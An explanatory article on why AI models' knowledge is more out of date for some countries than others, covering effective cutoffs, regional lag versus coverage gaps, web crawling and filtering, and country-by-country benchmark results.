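# Uneven freshness of AI models' knowledge across countries, and how models should signal it

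## What it means for a model to be out of date about a country

A language model is a computer system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that a company offers as a product, often with web search. Whatever the model can state without searching comes from its training text, which ends at some date, and developers usually publish one such date for each model. But text about some countries is scarcer, and some of it is older, so a model may be months behind on the United States and years behind on Chad. It may also have less information about Chad from any period, which is a separate problem. Most research measures how much information models have about different countries, and very little measures how old that information is.

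In December 2026, a user asks an assistant, with web search switched off, who heads the governments of two invented countries, Belmora and Tarsene. Belmora is rich, and newspapers all over the world write about it. Few write about Tarsene, which is small. The assistant replies that Belmora's prime minister is Harte and Tarsene's is Dubo.

Both answers are wrong. Harte took office in May 2025, and Quill replaced Harte in March 2026. Senna replaced Dubo in December 2023. The answer naming Harte is nine months out of date and the one naming Dubo is three years out of date, yet both have the same grammar and the same assured tone. The developer gives January 2026 as the model's cutoff.

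### How a model acquires a fact, and why it stops

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the word that did come next slightly more probable. This is repeated across an enormous body of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe the result as an approximation to the distribution of the training text, which is roughly how often each string of words appears in it.

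A model learns facts from patterns in its training text, not from records that someone enters. If thousands of passages mention "Prime Minister Harte of Belmora", the model's parameters come to favour "Harte" after the words "the prime minister of Belmora is", and its knowledge of who holds the office is little more than this tendency. One passage is seldom enough. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which knowledge builds up through many small updates during training and fades unless the text keeps repeating the fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also reports that how often a fact appears strongly predicts whether the model can recall it, across languages.

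This matters when a fact changes. By the time Senna takes over in Tarsene, the training text already holds several years of passages that name Dubo, which make a model less likely to give the new name. When Quill replaces Harte in Belmora, the world's newspapers supply thousands of new passages within a week, while Tarsene may get a few dozen in a year. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) identifies how often an entity appears in the text as the strongest predictor of whether further training updates a model's knowledge of it at all.

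After pretraining, developers post-train the model to answer questions and follow instructions, then release it. Its parameters stay fixed from then on while the world keeps changing. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) points out that retraining costs too much for a model to keep up with the web, which people edit every second. A model's knowledge can therefore become considerably out of date while the model is still in use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states on its documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* that this model has knowledge up to June 2026 and that the company will not retire it before September 2027. Anyone who uses it without search in its last months will be relying on knowledge more than a year old.

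Language models can give outdated answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones, as Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*. An article from 2022 calls Dubo the prime minister in the present tense, and its wording stays the same as it ages. A model that has learned from such articles repeats the statement in the same form, so its tone doesn't change when the fact goes out of date.

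### One published date, many actual ones

A model's declared cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data or of its reliable knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists April 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for each of its four current models. Neither page gives separate dates by country.

A model's knowledge cutoff is less definite than a single date suggests. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, while the documentation gives February 2025 as its "reliable knowledge cutoff", which Anthropic defines as the date through which the model's knowledge "is most extensive and reliable". The training text presumably covers the five months in between only thinly, because people go on writing about an event for years after it happens.

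A model's effective cutoff for a subject or country is the date up to which its knowledge of that subject or country is current. The term comes from Cheng and colleagues, who apply it to bodies of text such as Wikipedia and define it as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. In their example, a person asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, but the model's knowledge of the tax code stops at 2022, and the person has no way to notice. One cause they identify is that new crawls of the web contain many old copies of pages, so a recently dated collection can be full of older text.

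The most important quantity here is regional lag, the difference between one model's effective cutoffs for two countries or regions. In the invented case, the assistant names Harte, who took office in May 2025, so its knowledge of Belmora's government extends to at least that month. It also names Dubo, who left office in December 2023, so its knowledge of Tarsene's government seems to stop before then. For this one office, the lag is at least seventeen months.

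The estimate works only because Harte was new. Had Harte governed Belmora since 2009, the same answer would fit an effective cutoff anywhere between 2009 and 2026. A fact that rarely changes gives almost no information about the age of the knowledge behind it, and a model may look perfectly up to date about a country for no better reason than that its ruler has not moved. (Researchers who want an actual date need many facts, or many dated versions of one text.)

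A coverage gap, unlike lag, is a difference in how much a model knows about two countries, regardless of how old the facts are. A model can have one without the other. One model might be able to list the whole Tarsene cabinet of 2022, with portfolios and party memberships, but know nothing later, which is lag with hardly any coverage gap. Another might know that Senna is prime minister and nothing else about the country, which is a severe coverage gap with no lag on the one fact it has. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* says that a model's knowledge tends to be solid on well-covered topics and thin on rare, recent or niche ones. Applied to countries, this describes coverage and does not establish whether a model's knowledge is also older where it is thin.

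### Four conditions behind an answer

When the user asks about Tarsene, the assistant can be in any of four conditions.

| Condition | What the assistant does | Right-or-wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned who governs Tarsene | Declines to name anyone | No point |
| The model learned a fact that is still true | Names Senna | One point |
| The model learned a fact that is no longer true | Names Dubo | No point |
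| The model invents an answer | Names Falk, who never held the office | No point |

A stale answer, such as Dubo, was once true, whereas a fabricated one, such as Falk, never was. Fabrication often starts from the same ignorance as the first row, but here the model invents an answer. Kalai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect fabrication where text is sparse. They argue that for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn, the rate of fabrication after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, we should expect the model to invent birthdays at least a fifth of the time. The names of junior ministers in Tarsene are arbitrary in much the same way. Because the argument is about sparse text, it applies to coverage gaps and not to lag.

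An accuracy score alone does not show why a model gets more questions wrong about one country than another. Suppose an examiner asks a model a hundred questions about each of two countries, and it gets eighty right for Belmora and fifty for Tarsene. If, in the thirty extra failures, the model declined to answer or invented people, it has a coverage gap. If it named former ministers and quoted old prices, regional lag is one possible explanation. Another is that Tarsene replaces its ministers three times as often as Belmora. A model with the same effective cutoff for both countries would then give more stale answers about Tarsene, because more had changed there since the cutoff. To establish lag, the examiner has to look up when each wrong answer was last true.

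Some scoring schemes use more categories than right and wrong. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) marks factual answers as right, wrong or declined. This separates the first row of the table from the rest but counts both Dubo and Falk as wrong. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses four labels, current, behind, hallucinated and refused, which correspond closely to the four rows. Elbadry and colleagues also consider whether the named person was still in office at the model's cutoff. Under their scheme, Harte is "obsolete-current", the right answer on the cutoff date, and Dubo is an "anachronism", already wrong by then.

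The model could not have learned about Quill from training text up to January 2026. But Senna had been in office for two years by then, so a user who knows the declared cutoff would reasonably assume that the model knew this.

When a name matches nobody on the examiner's list, the list may be incomplete or may lack an alternative spelling. Both problems are probably more common for countries like Tarsene, where names are transliterated and public records are patchy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a failed match does not by itself show that the model made something up, or why it erred.

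The table leaves out the case where a model has learned both names but still gives the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) calls this parametric temporal conflict. The model favours the outdated name when the question has no date, but gives the newer one when asked who held the office "as of 2024". The answer "Dubo" is out of date whether or not the model has learned the newer name, so it doesn't by itself show that the model's knowledge of Tarsene stops in 2023.

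### Confidence, silence and warnings

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Suppose a model gives 80 per cent confidence to a hundred answers about Belmora, of which 95 are right, and to a hundred about Tarsene, of which 65 are right. Overall, 160 of the two hundred answers are right, which is exactly 80 per cent, so the model is perfectly calibrated on average. But for anyone who asks only about Tarsene, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The model therefore lacks regional calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy within each region separately.

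Abstention means declining to answer a question because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. It is the natural remedy for fabrication. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that invented answers are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. One obstacle is scoring. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model does best by guessing when a right answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

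Abstention helps much less with stale answers. The model learned from many agreeing sources that Dubo was prime minister, and it may recall the name with high confidence but have no indication of whether the fact is still true. Confidence that a fact is still true is separate from confidence in recalling it, and has to depend on how old the knowledge is and how often such facts change.

A stale answer therefore needs a different signal. A staleness warning is anything in an answer that indicates it may be out of date, whether a date, a stated doubt or a pointer to a current source. "Dubo was prime minister as of 2023, but that may have changed; the government's website will have the current name" contains all three. A generic warning can mislead users, however. If the assistant adds "my knowledge runs to January 2026" to its answers about both countries, the warning is accurate and useful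 for Belmora, but it leads the user to believe, wrongly, that Dubo was still Tarsene's prime minister in January 2026.

### Country is not language

A model's knowledge of a country is separate from its skill in that country's languages, though a model that performs poorly in Amharic will often perform poorly on Ethiopia too. A user can ask about Ethiopia in English, or about the United States in Amharic. French is an official language of both France and Chad, and a model can write excellent French even if its knowledge of Chad is years out of date.

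Translating one set of questions into twenty languages varies the language but keeps the country fixed. Poor results in Amharic show that the model handles Amharic badly, or that facts it learned from English text do not carry over to Amharic. They do not show that the model knows less about Ethiopia or that its knowledge of Ethiopia is older. Testing for a difference between countries requires keeping to one language and changing the country in the question.

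Country and language are linked through the sources a model learns from. Much of the news about a country's ministries and markets appears first, and sometimes only, in local languages. If the training text contains little Amharic, the model may miss recent Ethiopian events even when the user writes in English. In such cases language partly explains the difference between countries, but a comparison that changed country and language at the same time could not show this.

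### Who is affected

A traveller asks a model whether she needs a visa for Tarsene. The model's answer describes the old system, in which visitors could buy one at the airport. Tarsene has since moved to online applications, which she learns only at the check-in desk. Relying on similarly outdated answers, a charity addresses its request to a minister who left two years ago, and a student writes an essay on the policies of a government that has fallen. The people with most at stake are probably those who live in Tarsene, because they ask about it more than anyone else. They may notice at once that the model has named the wrong prime minister, but perhaps not that it has described a superseded rule on pensions or import duties.

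The same delay can make a model's price figures far more wrong for one country than for another. If prices in Belmora rise by 2 per cent a year, a three-year-old figure is about 6 per cent too low, which few users would mind. If prices in Tarsene rise by 50 per cent a year, the true price after three years is more than three times the model's figure.

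## Why text about some countries reaches training data late or not at all

When Senna replaced Dubo as prime minister of Tarsene, the news had to pass through several steps before any language model could learn it. A government office records an appointment, newspapers report it, and volunteers add it to Wikipedia. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, copies some of those pages, and a model's developer filters the copies. Each step can delay or lose a fact. A model may lag on a country if text about it arrives late, while text that never arrives mainly leaves a coverage gap. The best measurement of delay so far compares languages, not countries.

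### Records and news

Some of the delay comes before anyone writes an article. The United States holds a census every ten years, whereas the Democratic Republic of the Congo held one in 1984 and had not held another by 2024. Population figures for Congo are therefore projections from a count taken before most Congolese were born. A model that repeats the latest official estimate matches the public record, and its effective cutoff for Congo may be recent, but the record itself is old and more training text would not make it newer.

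A change of prime minister, by contrast, reaches the newspapers within hours almost anywhere, but it may take longer to reach Wikipedia. In *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?*, Fetahu, Anand and Anand (2015) compared the dates when the New York Times first mentioned people, places and organisations with the dates when their English Wikipedia pages were created, covering about 180,000 names from 2001 to 2007. Events got pages almost at once, but nearly 37 per cent of people got theirs more than a year after the newspaper first named them.

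These figures date from a time when Wikipedia still lacked many pages, and they do not compare countries. The study measures lag from the first time one American newspaper mentions a person, so it would miss any delay before that mention, which is the delay that matters most here. If the newspaper first mentioned a Tarsene minister two years into her term and a page followed within a week, the study would record a lag of one week. The study also measures when pages were created, but an outdated name usually appears on a page that has existed for years.

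Wikipedia editions seem to cover nearby events sooner. Fetahu and colleagues cite earlier work on the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami, which had a Japanese Wikipedia article after six minutes and an English one within the hour.

### One mayor in 86 encyclopedias

The clearest evidence of delay is a count of Wikipedia editions in *Architecture for a Multilingual Wikipedia* (Vrandečić, 2020). San Francisco elected London Breed as mayor in June 2018. Nine months later, 165 of Wikipedia's 292 language editions had an article on the city, and 86 of those named its mayor. Only 24 named Breed. The other 62 were out of date, naming earlier mayors such as Ed Lee, Gavin Newsom or Willie Brown. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, named Dianne Feinstein, who left office in 1988.

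A shortage of editors probably explains most of this. The English edition had more than 31,000 active contributors and the German one 5,500, while more than half of all editions had fewer than ten. The English edition changed the name the minute Breed took office. Eight of the 24 up-to-date editions needed no editor because they drew the name automatically from Wikidata, a database the editions share.

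But all 86 articles describe the same American city, so the count shows only that the age of a fact can depend on the language of the encyclopedia. To test for regional lag, such as whether articles about Chad are more out of date than articles about California, somebody would have to look up the mayors of a few hundred cities, in rich and poor countries, in the English edition alone. This would take little effort.

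Comparisons of whole tables have found more missing facts than outdated ones. In *INFOSYNC*, Khincha, Jain and colleagues (2023) compared infoboxes, the summary tables in Wikipedia articles, across 14 languages and proposed 603 corrections to live articles. Of these, 461 added a row that one language had and the other lacked. Only 70 replaced one value with another, and Wikipedia's editors accepted 52 of those. The replacements are weak evidence that the original values were outdated, because some of the rules behind them preferred the value from the language with more tables, or from the longer table. Two editions can also disagree for reasons unrelated to time. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (2025) gives the example of the Seven Summits, for which the Chinese, Italian and German articles have different death rates. The figures may come from different years, or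 only from different sources.

*Information Sharing Among Countries* (2025), a study of global brands' national websites, describes a case where information lagged by country even though the language was the same. An update to a Canadian site never reached the Swiss one, although both sites have French versions. Both countries are rich, however, and one example cannot show how common the problem is.

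### What the crawler brings back

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly releases each hold two to three billion web addresses, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026). The archive still covers only part of the web. It chooses which sites to visit, and how deeply, using a measure called harmonic centrality, according to Ostendorff (2026) in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*. A site scores high if short chains of links lead to it from many other sites. Ostendorff, who works for the foundation that runs the archive, simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. Taking sites in order of centrality instead of at random roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or, for Chad, .td) in the result. Ostendorff does not list the missing domains, but those of small countries seem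 likely to be among them.

Lateness, as distinct from scarcity, would come from the time between a crawler's visits. If a crawler reaches the website of Tarsene's government once a year, its latest copy of the cabinet page is on average six months old, whatever cutoff the developer declares. Data on how often crawlers return to sites in each country would be among the most useful figures on this subject, but Ostendorff's study has none.

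A crawler's coverage of a country may not simply follow the country's wealth. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compared the domains in Common Crawl's releases of July to September 2026 with the numbers in national registries. The crawls had recorded 23.7 per cent of Slovak domains, 22.7 per cent of Czech domains, 18.3 per cent of Hungarian domains and 13.4 per cent of domains in Germany, the richest of the four countries. Many registered domains presumably have little on them, so these percentages don't measure how much text the crawls missed.

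### Whose text is in the corpus

The best-known figures on where web text comes from are now old. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus of English text from an April 2019 Common Crawl release. They looked up the server locations of 175,000 of its pages and found 51.3 per cent in the United States. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1 per cent, Pakistan 0.06 per cent and Nigeria 0.03 per cent (about 27 pages), although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers.

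A server's location is an unreliable sign of which country a page's author is from. Dodge and colleagues point out that many websites are hosted in data centres far from their owners, and that internet providers may keep copies in several countries. If a Lagos newspaper rents server space in Virginia, sorting pages by server location would label it American. Server location is even less reliable for identifying the country a page is about, since a report on a Nigerian election may come from London.

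Domain endings do not reliably show a website's country. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) notes that Americans tend to use .com instead of .us. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) searched for place names on the pages where website owners describe themselves, using 10.3 million English-language sites from crawls between 2020 and 2023. This gave them a country for 63.2 per cent of the sites, whereas country endings would have covered 10.4 per cent. On their count, India comes third, behind the United States and the United Kingdom. Some of India's apparent absence from C4 may therefore be due to Indian sites being hosted on servers abroad.

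Newer studies count the countries that text mentions, which is closer to what a model could learn. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) uses captions from large collections of web images. In one collection, the number of captions that mention a country correlates with its GDP at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In another, the correlation is 0.81 with GDP and only 0.32 with population. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) finds that the United States accounts for between 13.55 and 21.18 per cent of the captions it could link to a country in four collections. In a fifth, the leading country is Iceland, probably because of a quirk in the source material. Captions are short and differ from ordinary articles, and the studies do not date them, so the counts are evidence that text about some countries is scarce, but not that it arrives late.

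*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb, a training corpus made from Common Crawl, for news articles from state and public media. The English part has 15.7 million pages from American outlets, 282,000 from Nigerian ones and 34,700 from Ethiopian ones. The list of 136 countries leaves out any country with 10,000 pages or fewer, and Chad is not on it.

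But the list doesn't rank countries by how well the corpus covers them. The outlets of St Kitts and Nevis, a state of about 50,000 people, supply 183,000 English pages, more than five times as many as Ethiopia's. India is missing because its state media work mainly through radio and television. Each article counts toward the outlet's home country, so an article about Chad by the French broadcaster RFI counts as French.

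Language adds to the shortage. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a multilingual model, lists the number of documents per language in FineWeb-2, FineWeb's counterpart for languages other than English. Arabic has 57.8 million documents, fewer than Czech's 62.7 million, even though Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries, including Chad.

A shortage of text could leave a model out of date even if every step before training were prompt, because a model needs many passages before it gives a new name instead of an old one. If it took a hundred passages, say, and Tarsene produced forty a year, a model trained within two and a half years after the change would still give the old name, Dubo. Only tests on models can show whether this happens, because document counts measure only what is in the training set.

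### Publishers that keep crawlers out

A website can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Many publishers now do this with AI companies' crawlers, and here rich countries may be the ones whose text is missing from training data. Lawenda cites a count by Fletcher in which 48 per cent of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. Blocking is more common among big sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 25.2 per cent of the thousand most visited websites blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, compared with 10.6 per cent of the top million.

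The effect is visible in the text that Li and colleagues collected. They divide outlets into editorially independent ones and ones that a government controls. In the English crawl of November 2024, independent outlets supplied 17.6 per cent of the state-media pages. By June 2025 their share was 5.7 per cent. The number of their pages had fallen several-fold while the controlled outlets' pages had changed far less, and Li and colleagues put this down to publishers opting out. All the British, Canadian, Australian and Irish pages in the collection come from independent outlets, and all the Russian and Chinese ones from controlled outlets. (The division is not simply one of wealth, since Singapore and Qatar are on the controlled side.)

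Blocking crawlers can make text late as well as scarce. If a broadcaster starts blocking them in 2024, they miss its new articles, but the older ones remain in earlier crawls. A corpus built in 2025 may then hold a decade of its reports and almost nothing from the last few months. On this evidence, a model's knowledge of Britain could, in principle, become older relative to its knowledge of Russia.

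If RFI or the BBC blocks an AI company's crawler, the company's model loses that outlet's recent reports on French or British politics and on Chad. The effect on what the model knows about Britain is probably small, because so many others write about it. The effect may be larger for Chad, since recent reports on it are often unavailable elsewhere. No one seems to have measured this. The effect would also differ between models, since some news outlets admit the crawler of a company that has bought a licence and block the rest.

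National differences in blocking can be accidental. Lawenda checked nearly 3.5 million websites in five countries in October 2026 and found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in Czechia. Default settings at web platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, adds the opt-out to its customers' files by default. This might reduce training data on Czech prices but would hardly affect data on Czech politics. The measured opt-out rates are probably too low, because Lawenda took the sites from Common Crawl's lists, which leave out sites that block its crawler. A random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry suggests that such lists miss about a third of Slovakia's opt-outs.

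### What filters discard

Developers then discard a large part of what crawlers collect. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) removed 40 per cent of their Portuguese pages as duplicates within a single crawl. They then tried two common sets of quality rules, based on features such as length and punctuation. One set removed about 20 per cent of the documents and the other about 43 per cent.

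Such rules remove a little more text from some regions than from others. When Lucy and colleagues applied one widely used set to English-language websites, it removed 31 per cent of pages from Eastern Asia and 30 per cent from Southern Asia, against 26 per cent from Northern America. Filters meant to keep only English text can also drop English pages from countries where people mix English with another language, because these filters assume that each page has only one language.

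Many developers also score pages with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise useful text. Which countries lose text this way depends on the classifier. Ostendorff tested several trained on English examples. One gave non-English websites a median score of 0.29 and English ones 0.0005, while another gave non-English websites 0.37 and English ones 0.49. Two developers could therefore start from the same crawl and end up with one corpus that favours English and another that favours other languages.

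The rules and classifiers make text scarcer regardless of its date, but incomplete removal of duplicates can favor older text. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the corpus again with every new release. Removing these repeats would reduce the 118 million articles that Li and colleagues found to 58 million. An article from 2022 that names Dubo has had more chances to be copied than one from 2025 that names Senna, and Tarsene has few new articles to outweigh it.

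## Comparing what models recall across countries and years

Several research groups have asked language models the same kinds of questions about many countries and compared the scores. All but one found that models know less about poor countries than about rich ones, which is a coverage gap. Accuracy scores alone don't show whether the models' knowledge of poor countries is also older. Some of the published figures can be used to separate missing knowledge from outdated knowledge, at least roughly, and by those figures most of the difference is due to missing knowledge.

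### The same statistics for every country

The simplest way to compare what models recall about different countries is to ask them the same questions about every country. For *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for eleven World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity, for each of about 200 countries. They scored each answer by its relative error, which is the difference between the model's figure and the true one, divided by the larger of the two. If the true figure is 100 and the model gives 50, the error is 0.5.

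The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the largest errors are all low-income countries, and the 15 with the smallest are all high-income ones. Every one of the 20 models had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best region and its worst. (For one model, access to documents from the web almost halved the error and nearly closed the gap between income groups.)

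Old figures cannot explain errors of this size. Moayeri and colleagues took the average for 2020 to 2022 as the true value, and they report that figures for 2018 differ from it by an average of 0.087. A model that had memorised the World Bank's 2018 tables perfectly, and nothing since, would therefore have had an error of about 0.09. Figures for poor countries may change faster than the average, but they would have to change about five times as fast to produce an error of 0.461.

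A second comparison supports this. When questions asked about 2016, the error averaged 0.498 for low-income countries and 0.351 for high-income ones, a gap of 0.147. When they asked about 2021, the gap was 0.133. If the models' knowledge of low-income countries had simply stopped earlier, the gap should have been wider for 2021. The comparison is rough, because the World Bank had no 2021 figures yet for carbon emissions, one of the statistics with the widest gaps. The comparison would also miss a lag of a year or two, since most of these figures barely change in that time.

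One analysis examined the age of the figures that models recall. When the question named no year, 13 of the 20 models gave answers closest to the figures for 2021, although some 2022 figures were already out. Moayeri and colleagues pooled all countries in this analysis, so the result is at best an effective cutoff for the world as a whole. Even that is doubtful, because five of the eleven statistics had no 2022 figures yet. These included access to electricity, which some models recalled accurately, so the comparison with 2022 uses a different and perhaps harder set of questions. Running the same analysis separately for Africa and Europe, on statistics that have figures for every year, would test regional lag directly and require no new answers from the models.

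The dates that models attach to figures are little help. Some answers cited a source, and 650 of them mentioned the World Bank, but their average error was 0.465, no better than that of other answers. In one case, the model's figure was far from the true value for the year it cited but close to the value for the following year.

### Statements from before and after a cutoff

*Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) compared periods as well as regions. It used 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions. Half are true and come from leading newspapers, and half are false claims that the news agency AFP had investigated. Half of the 600 date from before September 2021, the declared cutoff of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models tested, and the rest from after it. The models had to label each statement true, false or unclear.

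On the earlier statements, the models were right 86 per cent of the time for North America and 58 per cent for Africa, with the other four regions between 68 and 77 per cent. Each region's score rests on only 50 statements, and some of the labels are questionable. For example, the dataset marks as false a statement that rockets from Ethiopia's Tigray region hit the capital of Eritrea on 14 November 2020. News agencies reported the attack at the time and Tigray's leader confirmed it, so a model that knew the facts would have lost a point on Africa. The claim that AFP rejected may have been about a photograph.

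Abstention also affects these scores. Between OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, accuracy on Africa fell from 64 to 48 per cent, while accuracy on North America fell from 96 to 88. Both versions had the same declared cutoff, so the model seems unlikely to have lost its knowledge of Africa in three months. Over all regions, the June version gave 26 more "unclear" verdicts, which Mirza and colleagues count as wrong, and about 21 fewer right answers. Greater caution could therefore explain the entire overall fall, and perhaps most of the fall on Africa. Post-training can apparently widen a measured gap between regions without changing what the model knows about either.

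Mirza and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each feature of a statement changes the odds of a right verdict. The odds were more than a third lower for statements from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, and half as high for statements from after the cutoff. But the regression has separate terms for region and period, which assumes that the cutoff lowers the odds by the same proportion in every region. Regional lag would violate this. If GPT-4's knowledge of Africa stopped in 2020, African statements from early 2021 would already be unfamiliar, and the drop in accuracy at the September 2021 cutoff would be smaller than for North America. A term combining region and period would have tested for this, and reporting accuracy by quarter in each region would have been even better.

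### Questions from 22 countries' news

*TiEBe*, short for Timely Events Benchmark, comes closest to what such a test needs, because every question has a place and a year. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) started from Wikipedia pages such as "2021 in China", which list a country's notable events by date and link to news reports about them. They downloaded the reports and had a language model turn them into questions with answers. One question is who won re-election as president of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies in February 2019. The models under test answered the questions without seeing the reports.

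The first version, from January 2025, has 11,236 questions about five countries and the world as a whole, and Almeida and colleagues tested five models on it. The second, from May 2025, has 17,370 questions in English about events from 2015 to 2025, covering 22 countries and the world as a whole. They tested nine models on it, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Sabiá-3, from Maritaca AI, the Brazilian company where several of the researchers work.

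The instructions for writing questions rule out anything that might change, such as the current state of a negotiation. This keeps the answers valid, but it also prevents TiEBe from showing how often a model gives a stale answer. For example, "Dubo" is the correct answer to the question of who led Tarsene in 2021, and it will stay correct. Such a test can show where a model's knowledge of a country ends, since accuracy should drop for events after that point. If accuracy dropped in 2022 for Ethiopia and in 2024 for the United States, that would be regional lag.

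A language model marks each answer by checking it against the question and the expected answer, and is told to count refusals as wrong. In the first version, GPT-4o wrote the questions, answered them along with four other models, and marked all the answers, including its own. It came first with 68 per cent right, against 58 per cent for the runner-up. Some of that lead may come from its three roles, but there is no obvious reason why they would favour one country over another.

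All five models did best on the United States and the world as a whole. On average they correctly answered 61 per cent of the questions about the United States, 42 per cent of those about Portugal, 41 per cent for China, 40 per cent for Brazil and 29 per cent for France. Training text seems to affect how models rank on each country. Qwen2-70B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranked second of five on China and third or lower on every other country. Sabiá-3, whose developers trained it mainly on Portuguese-language text from Brazil, had its best rank on Brazil. But both models scored far below GPT-4o on their own countries, and both did much better on the United States than on their own countries.

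### How much of the gap comes from the dates of the questions

France ranks last mostly because its questions concern more recent events. Models presumably learn from far more text about France than about Portugal, but 71 per cent of the French questions in the first version concern 2023 or 2024, compared with 22 per cent of the American ones. GPT-4o's declared cutoff is October 2023, and its accuracy across all countries falls from 77 per cent for events of 2022 to 60 per cent for 2023 and 14 per cent for 2024.

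One way to see how much this matters is to assume that GPT-4o knew every country equally well and that only the year of the event affected its accuracy. Its score for a country would then be a weighted average of its overall accuracy for each year, with weights based on how many of that country's questions come from that year. This can be calculated from the published counts.

| Country | Questions about 2023–24 | Score expected from dates alone | Actual score |
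|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 69% | 70% |
| Brazil | 26% | 70% | 55% |
| Portugal | 8% | 74% | 56% |
| China | 40% | 57% | 48% |
| France | 71% | 44% | 39% |

France scores 31 points below the United States, but the dates of its questions alone would put it 25 points behind. Portugal is only 14 points behind the United States, but nearly all its questions concern years that GPT-4o should know well, and it scores 18 points lower than their dates would predict. Portugal therefore has the smallest gap in raw scores but the largest shortfall after adjusting for dates, and the adjustment moves France from last place among the four countries to first.

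The 25 points reflect which years Wikipedia's editors and the surviving news links happened to supply for France, so they are not evidence of lag. The 18 points aren't either, because more than nine tenths of the questions behind them are about 2022 or earlier, which means they are probably almost all coverage gap.

The second version of TiEBe deals with much of this problem by giving separate results for events before 2023, which the training data of all the models should include. Twelve of the other 21 countries trail the United States by 20 points or more across all events, and nine do on events before 2023. The largest gap is 41 points across all events and 40 on the older ones. Most of the gap therefore exists even for events that had been in the news for years before the models' training data ended.

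A long lag could also affect these older events. If a model's knowledge of Ethiopia stopped in 2019, it would do badly on Ethiopian events of 2020 to 2022, which would lower its average for events before 2023 too. Comparing only events of 2015 to 2018 would mostly avoid this problem. In the first version, the models are about as accurate for 2019–2022 as for 2015–2018, with no sign of an early decline. But two thirds of those questions are about the United States or the world as a whole, so a decline for Brazil or China alone would hardly change the overall accuracy.

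### Why the gap might have been expected to shrink

The similarity of the gaps on all events and on older ones does not prove that there is no lag, because of a floor effect. Models do badly on every country when the events fall after their knowledge ends. In the first version, the five models got between 11 and 17 per cent of the questions about 2024 right, presumably helped by a little late training data and some lucky guesses. Nearly every country is close to this floor for such events, so the gap between countries has to be small.

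Adding recent events should therefore shrink the average gap, if anything. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of questions right for Belmora and 40 per cent for Tarsene on older events, and 12 per cent for both on events after its cutoff. If a fifth of the questions are about recent events, the average gap falls from 40 points to 32. In TiEBe, however, the largest gap did not shrink, and the gap passed 20 points for three more countries.

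One possible reason is regional lag. If accuracy falls a year earlier on poorly covered countries than on the United States, the gap will be wider than usual for a time, which would offset the effect of the floor. The dates of the questions could have the same effect, because a country with many recent questions, as France had in the first version, falls further behind for that reason alone. Some of the models in the second version also have training data that runs into 2024, so the floor applies to fewer of their questions. The averages do not distinguish between these explanations, and the rise from nine countries to twelve could also come from a few countries moving from 19 points to 21.

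Comparisons in percentage points can mislead because accuracy has a floor. If accuracy falls from 80 to 40 per cent for Belmora and from 40 to 20 per cent for Tarsene, Belmora has lost twice as many points, but both have lost half their score. These figures give no reason to think the model is more up to date on one country than the other. A better measure of lag would compare the model's accuracy on each country's recent events with its accuracy on that country's older events, after subtracting what it can get right by guessing.

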